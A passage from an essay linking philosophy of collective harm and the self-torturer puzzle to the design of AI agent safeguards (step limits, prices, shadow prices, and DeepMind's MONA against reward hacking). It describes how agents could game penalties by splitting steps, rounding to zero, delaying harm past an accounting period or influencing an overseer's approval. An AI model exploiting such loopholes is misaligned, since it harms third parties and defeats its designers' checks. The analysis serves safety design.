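- *Ignoring tiny chances.* An engineer might dismiss a one-in-a-million daily chance that a reactor part will fail and cause a catastrophe. With many reactors, each containing many such parts, there would soon be a catastrophe.
- *Ignoring tiny effects on very many people.* Each extra car at rush hour may delay a thousand others by two seconds.
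- *Ignoring effects that nobody can perceive.* The harmless torturers make this mistake.

Correcting the mistake about tiny chances supports judging an act by its expected harm, but correcting the one about single acts leads to a different method. Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

This principle came from the case of the two simultaneous shots, either of which would have killed the victim. If only the effects of single acts count, neither shooter did anything wrong, which Parfit found absurd. But the victim would have lived if neither had fired, so they harmed the victim together and each acted wrongly. By the same principle, all 6,000 farmers acted wrongly.

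Some consequentialists would rather accept the conclusion that Parfit found absurd. Frank Jackson argues that if one person is certain to shoot, a second shot makes the world no worse. Kagan has the more practical worry that even if a group has a duty, it isn't clear how much of it each member inherits, or what members should do when the group's duty conflicts with their own.

### Which set counts?

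The principle needs a rule about who belongs to the harmful set. Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that bystanders are excluded. But more than one group can qualify. Any 1,001 of the 6,000 farms would, so every farm belongs to some smallest group.

Parfit also needed to exclude superfluous acts. Suppose a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The water will be shared equally among a thousand thirsty men, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. If the cart is already full, a further pint spills down a drain. Under Parfit's rule, a group is too large if it would do just as much good without one of its members, and nobody has a moral reason to join such a group.

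This rule excludes too much if a thousandth of a pint makes no difference to anyone's thirst. A thousand helpers then do no more good than 999, so the group of a thousand is too large. But 999 do no more good than 998, so that group is also too large, and the same reasoning continues for smaller groups. As Spiekermann explains, the philosophers Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka objected that Parfit can't assume both that one set of acts does the most good and that adding or removing an act makes no difference. Parfit conceded in 1986 that the rules left out the acts they were supposed to cover.

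In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why a torturer whose act makes no difference should count as one of the people who make a difference together. One answer is the philosopher Christopher Kutz's view that people take part in a collective act when they intend to do their share of it, and that they are then accountable for its results even if their share made no difference. If two friends have a picnic and one spreads the blanket on a flower bed, the other may owe the gardener an apology too.

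Nefsky finds two gaps in this. First, many collective harms, such as drivers polluting a city, involve no joint project that people intend to contribute to. Second, the friend who was fetching the drinks owes an apology but did nothing wrong, so someone can be accountable for a result without having acted wrongly.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that mere participation did not make the shots wrong. Petersson first doubts that the two shots together harm the victim. Parfit tests whether an act does harm by asking what would have happened without it. The smallest change that removes the pair of shots is to remove one of them, and the victim would still die.

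According to Petersson, each shot starts a process that will kill the victim unless the other does so first. This shared causal tendency puts both shots in the set and also makes them wrong. When the cod stock off Newfoundland collapsed, there may have been so much fishing that no single boat made a difference. If we blame a particular fisherman, it is because his catch was part of what destroyed the stock, not because he belonged to a union or worked alongside the others.

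This better explains who belongs to the set. Every draw lowers the water table and so tends to make the wells fail, while a farmer who draws from a different aquifer isn't involved. But it makes the set much less important, because a fact about the single act explains why the act is wrong. It also leaves open how strong a tendency must be to make an act wrong. The first draw lowers the table as much as the five-thousandth, yet few people would condemn a farm that took one draw from a full aquifer and stopped.

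### Parfit's change of mind

Parfit went further and gave up the principle. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together.

The draft depends on a distinction between what would be right if we knew all the relevant facts and what is right given what we have reason to believe. Suppose ten miners are trapped by rising floodwater in one of two shafts, with an equal chance of either. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and nobody if they are in the second. Closing the second gate saves all ten only if they are in the second shaft. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. We ought to close the third, even though we know that closing one of the others would save all ten. In Parfit's view, decisions and blame should be based on expected results, which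 makes the shooters easier to judge.

If neither shooter knew about the other, each expected to kill someone who would otherwise have lived, so each acted wrongly. If they planned the killing together, each did wrong earlier by agreeing to it, since the agreement made the other more likely to shoot. In cases such as pollution, where there is often no agreement, holding back may require no sacrifice and will help if enough other people do the same, so anyone who sees the slightest chance of that should hold back. Parfit can explain all of these judgments by the expected effects of single acts.

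Parfit sketches two further reasons for judging acts one at a time. First, the harmful group has to exclude acts like pouring a pint into a full cart, and we can identify those only by asking what each act contributes. Second, we need to know how strong a reason each person has not to act. An equal share of the total harm measures this correctly only when every act does the same amount of harm. When each act does more harm than the last, an equal share understates the harm of the late ones.

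Parfit also returns to the torturer who acts alone, replacing him with an innocent nephew who presses the button on the torturers' day off. The nephew hears that lightning has already turned the machines halfway up. He is acting alone if this is true, but he has joined a group if other torturers turned them up. The victims feel the same in either case, and Parfit thinks the act is equally wrong.

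Parfit still sees a practical use in thinking about groups, because people find it hard to care about a tiny effect on each of a million strangers. But a better remedy is to imagine the whole effect of one's act falling on a single person. Someone who would never impose that much pollution on one neighbour has just as much reason not to spread it over a city.

Under the new view, a farmer who is certain that 5,999 others will draw water does no expected harm by joining them, and would make what Parfit considers a pointless sacrifice by holding back. Parfit might still criticise the farmer's motives, but can no longer say that the draw is wrong because of what the farmers do together. The argument about the torturers also relies on Parfit's belief that pain can get worse without anybody noticing, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that belief.

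### What other people might still do

Spiekermann and Nefsky both look for a position between these methods. Spiekermann accepts that a single step may cause no pain of its own, but changes how we work out its consequences. The usual method is to hold everyone else's acts fixed and ask what difference the step makes. Spiekermann asks what it might do in combination with acts that other people may or may not perform.

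Suppose a victim can always feel two extra turns of a switch but never one. Each torturer's turn then belongs to many pairs that the victim could feel. If it is uncertain whether the other torturer in a pair will act, the pair might increase the victim's pain. Spiekermann counts this possible increase as expected harm, and holds that each turn is wrong because it contributes to that expected harm.

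The answer changes once the other acts are settled. If 999 torturers have already turned their switches, the last turn can't combine with any act still undecided, and Spiekermann considers it permissible. Parfit's nephew would also be acting permissibly. Spiekermann says the same of someone who pours a pint of water into a flood whose size nothing can now change. These verdicts may seem too lenient, and Spiekermann presents the theory only as a sketch. The theory also needs an unusual notion of consequences, because the effect of a pair of acts isn't an effect of either act alone.

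Nefsky argues that appeals to participation and fairness fail unless the act could play a significant part in bringing the result about. In a companion paper on helping without making a difference, Nefsky argues that an act can play such a part even if it makes no difference. It can help to bring about a good result if, when the person acts, the result might still fail to happen partly because too few people act in that way. Pouring a pint into the cart helps if the cart is half empty, because the men may still go thirsty for lack of pints, but not if it is already full.

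On this account, a farmer who holds back can help save the wells as long as enough others might also hold back. Once 5,000 draws have happened, or are certain to, holding back can no longer help. So Nefsky and Spiekermann both make the verdict depend on whether the outcome is still open, and neither has to identify a single step that triggers the harm.

### When the two methods agree

The table compares the methods for a farmer who is deciding whether to make a single draw, which would earn 1 unit.

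| Other farms that will draw | Expected harm of this draw | Would it belong to a set that harms? |
|---|---|---|
| 2,999, for certain | 0 | No |
| 4,999, for certain | 20,000 | Yes |
| 5,999, for certain | 0 | Yes |
| Any number from 0 to 9,999, equally likely | 2 | About an even chance |

The draw is acceptable under both methods if 2,999 others also draw, and wrong under both if 4,999 do. If the farmer has no idea how many others will draw, the expected harm is twice the gain, and there is also a substantial chance of joining a harmful set. The methods give different verdicts when the farmer is certain that the others will do more than enough damage by themselves.

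People can seldom be that certain. Jackson and Gruzalski both think that, in real life, someone who says "it would have happened anyway" usually couldn't have known that. Petersson replies that the excuse may well have been true of the Newfoundland cod. But expected harm depends on what the crews had reason to believe when they set out, so a crew that didn't know how close the stock was to collapse couldn't use the excuse, even if it later proved true.

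Even when an act is wrong by both methods, they may give different answers about how bad it is. Expected harm is a number that depends on how far away the tipping point is likely to be and how steeply the harm rises. Judging the act by its set gives no number unless we divide the set's total harm among its steps, and an equal share is accurate only if each step adds the same amount of harm or the agent has no idea where its step falls.

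The hardest row of the table also looks different when one agent makes all 6,000 draws. A farmer may have good reason to treat 5,999 other people's choices as settled, but the agent can change its own future draws. If it treated them as settled, it would calculate that each draw makes no difference and keep pumping until the wells failed, although it could have saved them by stopping in time.

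## One agent choosing again and again

An agent that makes every draw itself has to decide when to stop. Whenever it stops, one more draw would earn a little more and hardly lower the water level. Philosophers have studied this problem using a case where one person makes every choice and also suffers the results.

### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a person who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings. Each week the wearer may try out all the settings, but must then return the dial to where it was and either leave it there or move it up by one. The wearer gets $10,000 for each move up but can never move the dial back down.

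Someone who accepts every offer reaches the last setting after 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years. By then they have $10 million and are in so much pain that they would gladly give it all back to return to 0. White (2015) points out in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the pain needn't be especially intense at any one moment, because it will last for the rest of the wearer's life. Yet every week the wearer seems to have what Quinn calls "a clear and repeatable reason" to turn the dial again.

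White notices the same reasoning outside a doughnut shop. One doughnut would be delicious and would make practically no difference to White's weight, health or bank balance. This is true however many White has already eaten.

The dial works like the one on Elga's discomfort machine, but only the self-torturer turns it. The puzzle remains even though the no-difference argument fails. Elga's lottery gives the self-torturer good reason to believe that at least one setting is worse than the one below it, but a tiny increase in pain might still seem worth $10,000. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) raise the payment to $100,000 in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, and think the case is just as puzzling if the self-torturer can barely feel each step, or feels it slightly.

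### Preferences that run in a circle

The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000, but also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. These preferences form a cycle, so for every setting there is another that the self-torturer prefers.

Preferences can also form much shorter circles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Jay, who is choosing between a very stimulating job with low pay, a fairly stimulating job with decent pay, and a dull job with very high pay. Jay prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because neither increase in pay is big enough to make up for the duller work. But the third job pays so much more than the first that Jay prefers the third to the first.

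The standard theory of rational choice rules out circular preferences, partly because they can make a person lose money for nothing. In an example of what philosophers call a money pump, Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap one computer for another he prefers. He starts with C, pays to swap it for B, pays again for A, and pays a third time for C. He now has the computer he started with and three dollars less.

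It is harder to say which of the self-torturer's choices is the mistake. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine a self-torturer who forgets the earlier steps, believes that an accident caused his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems sensible each time he takes the money, even if he ends up in agony. The ordinary self-torturer seems foolish, though he makes the same choices for the same stakes and differs only in knowing about the series.

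Tenenbaum and Raffman therefore think a good solution must let someone accept any single offer, however much pain they are already in, but forbid them to accept the whole series. They call this requirement Non-Segmentation. A per-step check can't make this distinction, because it has no more information about the earlier steps than the amnesiac does.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

Quinn's answer is to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it. Neighbouring settings are too similar to help with the choice, so the self-torturer should compare settings that are further apart, such as 0, 50 and 100. White describes a rule for this from the philosopher Erik Carlson. If the self-torturer prefers 300 to every lower setting on the list, but finds 350 clearly worse than one of them, they should plan to stop at 300. If the comparisons are still unclear, they should space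 the settings further apart.

Once the dial reaches 300, setting 301 feels the same and pays another $10,000, so it is hard to see why the self-torturer shouldn't revise the plan. Quinn replies that a reasonable plan remains binding if the person who made it correctly anticipated all the facts. The self-torturer knew from the beginning that 301 would look better than 300, and so has learned nothing that would justify changing the plan.

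The philosopher Michael Bratman defends keeping to the plan on different grounds. A self-torturer who abandons the plan at 300 has little reason to expect to keep to any later plan, and will probably go on to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this. They consider someone who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead, with more money and an acceptable amount of pain. They see no reason to call the extra step irrational, since nothing forced this person to go beyond 26.

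White objects that a plan can explain the mistake only if the self-torturer has made a plan. Someone who never plans, and assumes they will stop before the pain gets too bad, may go all the way to 1,000 and so make a terrible mistake without breaking any resolution. The mistake can't just be their failure to plan, because another person with no plan might stop at a sensible point and avoid it.

This is a serious problem for a theory of why the choices are irrational, but it matters less to someone designing an agent, who can make sure the agent has a plan. The designer's main problem is giving the agent a reason not to take another step at setting 300.

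### Projects without a sharp end

Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer needs a plan. They compare the case to writing a book. An author has to spend many hours at the desk, but no particular hour is necessary, and reading one more newspaper article won't prevent the book from getting finished. An author who always reasons this way will never finish it. They call writing a book a vague project, because no precise set of actions is just enough to complete it.

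In their view, a pattern of actions can be irrational even if no single action in it is. The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live a life relatively free of pain. Because of these projects, the self-torturer must stop somewhere acceptable, and is permitted to refuse an offer even when accepting it would be the better choice at that moment. Someone who receives only one offer has no such permission, because taking the money once doesn't threaten a relatively pain-free life.

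Tenenbaum and Raffman's account also covers harms that depend on chance. If each cigarette carries the same 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a fatal cancer, someone who smokes twenty a day for 27 years, or about 200,000 in total, has roughly an 86% chance of getting the cancer. If the pleasure is also the same every time, every choice is the same. According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, standard theory then allows a person with stable preferences to smoke always or never, but not to enjoy a few cigarettes and quit, which they find implausible.

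White thinks the account is incomplete because it doesn't explain when the permission applies. Suppose a nuclear power station near your office is leaking radiation. You are writing an article, which is a vague project, but you could easily finish it at home. It would be absurd to justify staying at your desk by saying that writing is the kind of thing the project requires. The obvious fix is to require you to take an option that greatly advances one project when refusing it would make no appreciable difference to any other. But this would also require the self-torturer to take the money every time.

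The account gives little guidance about when to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that people manage this all the time, as when someone browsing the web stops with enough time left to finish a memo. That may be true of people, but a designer can't assume that an artificial agent will be able to do the same.

### Is some step already a bad bargain?

The self-torturer's reasoning looks like the sorites paradox about heaps. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer looks for the point where pain becomes unbearable and also judges at every step whether a little more pain is worth the money. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, answers that this judgement can produce a sorites paradox too.

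Elson begins with a shepherd who needs to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall, ten hours from now. The cairn is worth 200 units to him and takes exactly 15 stones. Each stone takes half an hour to move and means missing a television programme worth 4 units. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then start work, for a net gain of 200 − 60 = 140.

Each programme the shepherd watches leaves one stone fewer for the cairn. Twenty stones make a cairn and five don't, so it can't be true that one stone never matters, even though one more programme always seems safe because nobody can say exactly how many stones a cairn needs. Standard theory therefore doesn't imply that the shepherd should keep waiting. Elson argues that the self-torturer's overall benefit similarly rises, peaks and then falls. The location of the peak is vague, so the self-torturer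 should stop somewhere in the zone where it might be.

Chappell's *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion by averaging. If a hundred steps together cause more harm than the money is worth, the average step also causes more harm than its payment is worth. The early steps may still be worthwhile, because $10,000 means more to a poor person than to a millionaire. But then some of the later steps must not be worth taking, even when we consider them separately.

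The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Every step adds pain that cancels out 2,800 units of benefit, and each payment is worth 3 units less than the one before.

| Step | Value of the payment | Cost of the added pain | Result of this step | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,997 | 2,800 | +1,197 | +1,197 |
| 400 | 2,800 | 2,800 | 0 | +239,400 |
| 401 | 2,797 | 2,800 | −3 | +239,397 |
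| 800 | 1,600 | 2,800 | −1,200 | −1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,800 | −1,800 | −301,500 |

Step 401 is the first that leaves the self-torturer worse off, but the net loss is only 3 units on a payment worth 2,797, too small for anyone to notice. Continuing for ten steps after step 400 would lose 165 units, less than a tenth of one per cent of what the self-torturer has gained by then. Losses this small may be why it seems harsh to call someone irrational for planning to stop at 25 and stopping at 26.

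Tenenbaum and Raffman object that larger payments could slow the fall in the money's value, so that the self-torturer might want to give everything back before reaching a step that looked bad. This is impossible if each setting has a definite value, because a running total can't fall from above zero to below it unless some step reduces it, and larger payments can only delay that step. In *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), Chappell replaces the money with a short burst of pleasure. Each turn gives this pleasure and a permanent increase in pain, both of constant value, and a thousand turns would be terrible. Chappell concludes that even the first turn is a mistake.

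Chappell also criticises the idea that avoiding pain is a vague project. If a life stops being "relatively pain-free" somewhere between 20 and 25 points of pain, someone who cared about that label might rather go from 0 to 19 points than from 19 to 25. Chappell thinks this would be ridiculous, since the first increase is more than three times as large.

The averaging argument assumes that harms and benefits have definite sizes, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks circular preferences can be rational. It also conflicts with Non-Segmentation. In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, Budolfson (2024) describes a person who starts exactly at the best setting, knows this, and receives a single offer to move up by one. Even then, accepting an extra $10,000 for a trivial amount of pain may seem reasonable. Elson also leaves part of the original puzzle unsolved.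 He says nobody has fully explained how a step's pain could outweigh $10,000 if the step really feels no different.

An agent that gives every outcome a single number can't have circular preferences, so Chappell's argument applies to it. But an agent that only checks whether each gain is worth the extra harm could easily miss a loss as small as the one at step 401, and then miss every loss after it.

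Budolfson doubts that the self-torturer could find the best setting in advance. Trying a setting for a few minutes doesn't show what it is like to live with the pain for years, or how much the money will help. Budolfson advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed the best point, then stopping. This works well when going slightly too far does little harm, as in the table. It would be disastrous at the farm, where the agent might have no clear sign that it had gone too far until the neighbours' wells had failed.

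### Judging the whole series

Andreou (2015), in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, argues that philosophers have misdescribed the puzzle. They usually find it puzzling that rational choices take the self-torturer to a setting that the self-torturer likes less than the starting one. But the self-torturer's preferences run in a circle, so whichever setting they choose, they would prefer another. Even someone who sensibly stops at setting 300 would prefer 301. Preferring 0 to 1,000 therefore isn't enough to make stopping at 1,000 irrational.

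Andreou's solution is that people also judge outcomes without comparing them. Setting 300 might be great and setting 1,000 terrible. To be rational, the self-torturer must avoid ending up with a terrible outcome when a great one was available, even if this means refusing a setting they prefer. The boundary between great and terrible outcomes can be vague.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, replies that comparisons are enough if we apply them to the whole series. The self-torturer prefers setting 1,000 to 999 and perhaps to a few others just below it, but prefers 300 to 1,000 and to all of those. Thoma would forbid the self-torturer to end up at any setting if they prefer some other setting both to it and to everything they like less than it. Both solutions require us to give up the view that rationality concerns only one moment's choice at a time.

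Under White's own solution, the self-torturer may move up at each step only if the move could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not they made one. Someone at setting 399 should therefore ask whether 400 is better than every earlier setting, including 0, and not just better than 399.

This may look like the sunk cost fallacy, since the self-torturer can't go back to 0. White replies with the example of someone who promised to buy milk on the way home. If the nearest shop has closed early, the inconvenience of going further may excuse them. But if it closed while they were in the pub, they should make the longer trip. They are responsible for the evening as a whole, and it would have been wrong to plan an evening at the pub followed by no milk. Similarly, the self-torturer is responsible for going from 0 to 400.

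White's rule applies only if the agent could have planned at the start and nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly since. It may also fail once the agent has passed every sensible stopping point. White doubts that we can say whether a plan to stop at 998 is more or less unreasonable than a plan to stop at 999. An agent that considers the whole series only at that late stage may need to make a new plan from where it is.

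### What one agent can do that many people can't

Unlike the farmers, a single agent doesn't need anyone else's cooperation. It can adopt a policy of stopping after 4,000 draws, and if it follows that policy, the wells survive.

The agent does have to cooperate with itself over time. At draw 4,000, it can reconsider the policy, and the next draw will look as attractive as the earlier ones did. The self-torturer can also feel the pain getting worse, but the farm's agent gets no such warning because any harm from the pumping falls on the neighbours.

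A stopping plan, such as an impact budget that caps the total impact of an agent's steps, will therefore do little good if the agent can revise it whenever one more step looks worthwhile. But a plan that nobody can ever revise would be foolish if the agent discovered that the wells were deeper than anyone had thought. Quinn and White both let an agent reconsider its plan when unforeseen facts emerge. The discovery about the wells would justify reconsidering, but the appeal of one more draw would not, because the agent could have predicted that appeal before making the first draw.

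## Limits and prices on single steps

The simplest safeguards do without a stopping plan and test each step as it comes. One is the per-step limit used at the farm, which allows a step if its cost c is no more than a fixed amount e. Another is a per-step price, a penalty in proportion to the step's cost. An agent under a price tries to maximise the sum, over all its steps, of

r − λc

where r is the reward for a step and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the price of one unit of cost.

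### What each rule guarantees

If no step does more than e of harm, then T steps do at most T × e. An agent can reach that maximum by taking every step at the limit, and the maximum grows as long as the agent keeps running. A designer who wants to keep the total within D could set e at D/T, but would have to know T in advance, and the limit might then rule out useful steps. The farm's limit of 1 mm allows every draw of 0.1 mm. To make sure that 10,000 draws lowered the water table by less than 500 mm, the owner would need a limit below 0.05 mm, which would forbid every 0.1 mm draw.

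A price gives a different guarantee. Suppose the agent can always choose the null action, which means doing nothing for one step, at no cost and for no reward. An agent that maximises its total reward R minus λ times its total cost C will never accept a result below zero, because it could get zero by doing nothing. So λC is at most R, and

C ≤ R/λ

The agent must earn an average of at least λ units of reward for each unit of cost. But the reward R has no upper limit, so neither does the cost C, and an agent that earns enough reward can do any amount of harm.

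A limit forbids a single very harmful step whatever the reward, but under a price the agent will take the step if the reward is large enough. That is dangerous if the reward is a poor measure of what people want.

### All or nothing at the farm

Each draw earns 1 unit and lowers the water table by 0.1 mm, so at a price of λ per millimetre it is worth 1 − 0.1λ to the agent. If the price is below 10, the agent never stops drawing. If it is above 10, the agent never starts, and the farm loses the income from 4,999 harmless draws. At exactly 10, the agent is indifferent and has no more reason to stop after 4,999 draws than at any other point.

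The same thing can happen when designers train a neural network with a requirement added to its objective as a fixed penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a small example in *Position*. The goal is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below some limit, say 0.5. The best choice is π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. If a penalty replaces the requirement, so that the goal is to minimise cos x + c sin x, no value of c gives π/6. Any c below 1 gives π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit, and any c above 1 gives 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is as large as it can be.

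A graph of every available policy's reward against its cost shows why. Choosing the best policy at a constant price is like sliding a straight ruler, tilted to match the price, across the graph and taking the last point it touches. The ruler can't reach a point that sits in a dent. The pump's graph is a straight line, so the ruler last touches one end or the other, or the whole line when the price is exactly 10.

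A constant price can work if each step earns less than the one before. Suppose the first draw earns almost 2 units because the crops are dry, and draw number k earns 2 − k/5,000. At a price of 11 per millimetre, each draw costs the agent 1.1 units. The agent stops after 4,500 draws, when the water table has fallen 450 mm and the wells still work. But if the crops become worth 50% more, the agent makes 6,333 draws at the same price, and the wells fail.

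The price sets how much the agent must earn for each millimetre the water table falls, so the total fall depends on what the crops are worth. Ramirez and colleagues make this complaint about penalties in general. Designers usually have to find the right penalty by trial and error. In one case, where a network had to remove at least half of its connections, the search took seven full training runs, while a method that worked directly on the requirement could do it in one. Trial and error would be much worse at the farm, where the neighbours lose their wells if the price is too low. Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability. Raising a stated limit visibly relaxes a rule, but lowering a penalty has the same effect and can pass for routine tuning.

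### Where a price works better

They object to penalties that stand in for firm requirements but accept that penalties may suit softer preferences. A price is the better tool when harm simply adds up and steps differ in value.

Suppose an agent books deliveries, and each kilometre of driving does 20p worth of harm through noise and fumes. A limit of 50 km per trip would forbid a 60 km trip to deliver medicine worth £500, but allow a 40 km trip to deliver a £2 pen. A price of 20p per kilometre would add £12 to the first trip and £8 to the second, so the agent would deliver the medicine but not the pen. The price would also give the agent a reason to look for a shorter route to the patient, whereas the limit would give it no reason to prefer one route under 50 km to another.

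Pricing requires no record of earlier trips. If the price equals the real harm, every trip the agent makes does more good than harm, and so do the trips combined. This works because the thousandth kilometre does as much harm as the first. It also requires the designer to know the real harm and the agent to value the deliveries correctly.

### Cutting a step into pieces

An agent can often choose the size of its steps, and some penalties give it an incentive to take many small ones. Suppose the penalty for each step is the square of the fall in the water table, measured in millimetres. One fall of 10 mm incurs a penalty of 10² = 100. A hundred falls of 0.1 mm incur 0.01 each, or 1 in total, although the water ends up at the same level. In general, dividing a fall of d into n equal parts reduces the total penalty from d² to d²/n, so an agent that can divide its steps finely enough incurs almost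 no penalty.

Designers may have a good reason to square a penalty, since squaring discourages large, sudden changes. But an agent could still empty an aquifer slowly and incur little penalty. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | One fall of 10 mm | A hundred falls of 0.1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Square of each fall | 100 | 1 |
| Size of each fall | 10 | 10 |
| Size of each fall, rounded to the nearest millimetre | 10 | 0 |
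| Limit of 1 mm per fall | forbidden | allowed |

A penalty on the size of each change, ignoring its direction, closes this loophole. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never more than the length of a route through other points:

|s₂ − s₀| ≤ |s₁ − s₀| + |s₂ − s₁|

Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the water levels before, between and after two steps. The left side is the penalty for one large step and the right side is the total penalty for two smaller ones, so splitting a step can't reduce the penalty. Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, applies this reasoning to a penalty on changes in how well an agent could achieve a range of goals. Dividing the steps more finely never lowers that penalty, and a later step can't cancel any of it, because each step adds zero or a positive amount.

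This has its own drawback. An agent that opens a door and shuts it again is penalized twice under such a penalty, but would not be penalized at all if the designer counted the two movements as one step. Turner leaves open whether a good penalty should stay the same no matter how finely the steps are divided.

The third row of the table shows how rounding reopens the loophole. A price gives the agent a reason to look for steps that round to zero, because it is charged nothing for them.

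### Harm that arrives later

Most reinforcement-learning agents discount the future, multiplying a reward or penalty that is t steps away by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. If a step's reward and penalty arrive together, discounting shrinks both by the same factor and the agent's decision doesn't change. But if the reward arrives now and the penalty later, discounting shrinks only the penalty, so the agent can take a step whose penalty is larger than its reward.

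Suppose the wells fail 1,000 steps after the draw that causes the failure, because water moves slowly through rock. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the neighbours' loss of 20,000 units counts as only 20,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.86 units, when the agent decides whether to make that draw. This is less than the 1 unit the draw earns, so the agent makes it.

Discounting can also restore the incentive to split a harm into small steps. At a price of 5 per millimetre, a sudden fall of 10 mm incurs a penalty of 50. If the agent gets its reward at the start and can spread the fall over a hundred steps, discounting shrinks the later penalties and reduces the total to about 32.

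A fixed accounting period makes the problem worse, because anything that happens after it isn't counted. Turner calls delaying an effect until after the period ends "impact shunting". The obvious remedy is to charge for the cause instead of waiting for the harm. The farm can charge for each millimetre as the pump removes the water, long before any well runs dry, but it still needs to know how much harm each millimetre will eventually cause.

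### A price that rises with the total

At the farm, that cost depends on how far the water table has already fallen. Economists therefore let the price change with the stock, the amount that has built up so far. They call the right price the shadow price, because it reflects a real cost even if nobody charges it. Suppose the farm can safely make 4,999 draws, and a coming drought will make every one of them worth 3 units. A draw this week earns 1 unit but uses up one that would earn 3 in the drought, so its shadow price is 3 and the agent should wait.

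Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, work out the shadow price for an activity, such as burning fuel, that adds to a stock of pollution. At level x, the activity brings a benefit of 2x − x²/2 per period, so someone who ignored the future would choose x = 2. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe that ends all benefits becomes possible, and it arrives one period later on average.

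If everyone knows that the tipping point is at a stock of 10, the best level of activity, x, starts at about 0.59 and falls to about 0.20 just before the stock reaches 10. The shadow price is the extra benefit the decision-maker gives up by holding back. Here it equals 2 − x, so it rises from about 1.41 to about 1.80. Holding back also delays the crossing from period 5 to about period 25.

If nobody knows where the tipping point is, the price also has to depend on beliefs about its location. In one of Guillouet and Martimort's cases, there is a 90% chance that the stock has already passed the tipping point at the start and a 10% chance that it lies ahead, at a stock of 10. The best level of activity starts much higher, at about 1.85, because there is probably nothing left to protect. But each period without a catastrophe is evidence that the tipping point still lies ahead and that there is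 still something to protect, which is a reason for more caution. After five such periods, the chance that the stock has already passed the tipping point is down to about 6%, and the best level of activity is lower than it would be with a known tipping point.

A rising price solves the all-or-nothing problem at the farm. Suppose the wells could fail once the water level has fallen by anywhere from 400 to 1,000 mm, with every point in that range equally likely, and that the owner will switch off the pump if the wells fail. For each draw, the agent charges itself a price equal to the expected harm.

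| Fall so far | Chance that the next draw ruins the wells | Price of the next draw |
|---|---|---|
| Below 400 mm | 0 | 0 |
| 400 mm | 1 in 6,000 | 3.3 |
| 600 mm | 1 in 4,000 | 5 |
| 900 mm | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |

Each draw earns 1 unit, so the agent makes 4,000 draws and stops. No constant price could have produced this result.

Even a correct shadow price does not cap total harm. If each draw earned 5 units, the agent would continue until the water table had fallen 600 mm, with a one-in-three chance of having ruined the wells by then. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, the best policy also eventually crosses the tipping point, because stopping altogether would bring no benefit. If nobody switches off the pump, a patient agent may even gain by ruining the wells on purpose. Further draws do no more harm once the wells have failed, so an agent that can make more than 25,000 draws profits by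 paying the 20,000 units and continuing to pump. A designer who thinks the neighbours have a right to their water needs a firmer constraint than a price.

Setting a rising price also requires an accurate record of the stock and of what its history implies. *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) examines what happens when officials ignore that history. In its model, a series of officials each hold power briefly. Every official can see the current stock but starts with the same fixed belief about the tipping point, and ignores the evidence from all the earlier quiet years. Officials who are too ready to believe that the damage is already done see less reason to hold back, and they pollute too much. A simple cap on early activity can then improve the outcome, but the proof covers only a very brief cap, and only cases where the possible later tipping point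 is either very near or very far away. If the officials are too optimistic instead, the same formula can give a minimum level of activity.

An AI agent that starts each session with a gauge reading and no memory is in much the same position as these officials. A crude limit may serve it better than a sophisticated price that it calculates from mistaken beliefs.

### Approval from someone who looks ahead

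Instead of a formula, a far-sighted overseer can judge each step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), at Google DeepMind. It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. It specifically addresses multi-step hacks, which require at least two steps to earn the high reward.

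Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected later rewards. Under MONA, the agent chooses the action that maximises

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be later. What actually happens later has no effect on the reward for this action. An agent therefore gains nothing by setting up a trick that will pay off ten steps from now, unless the overseer happens to like the first step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

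The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Two of the settings used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and there both methods received the same step-by-step rewards.

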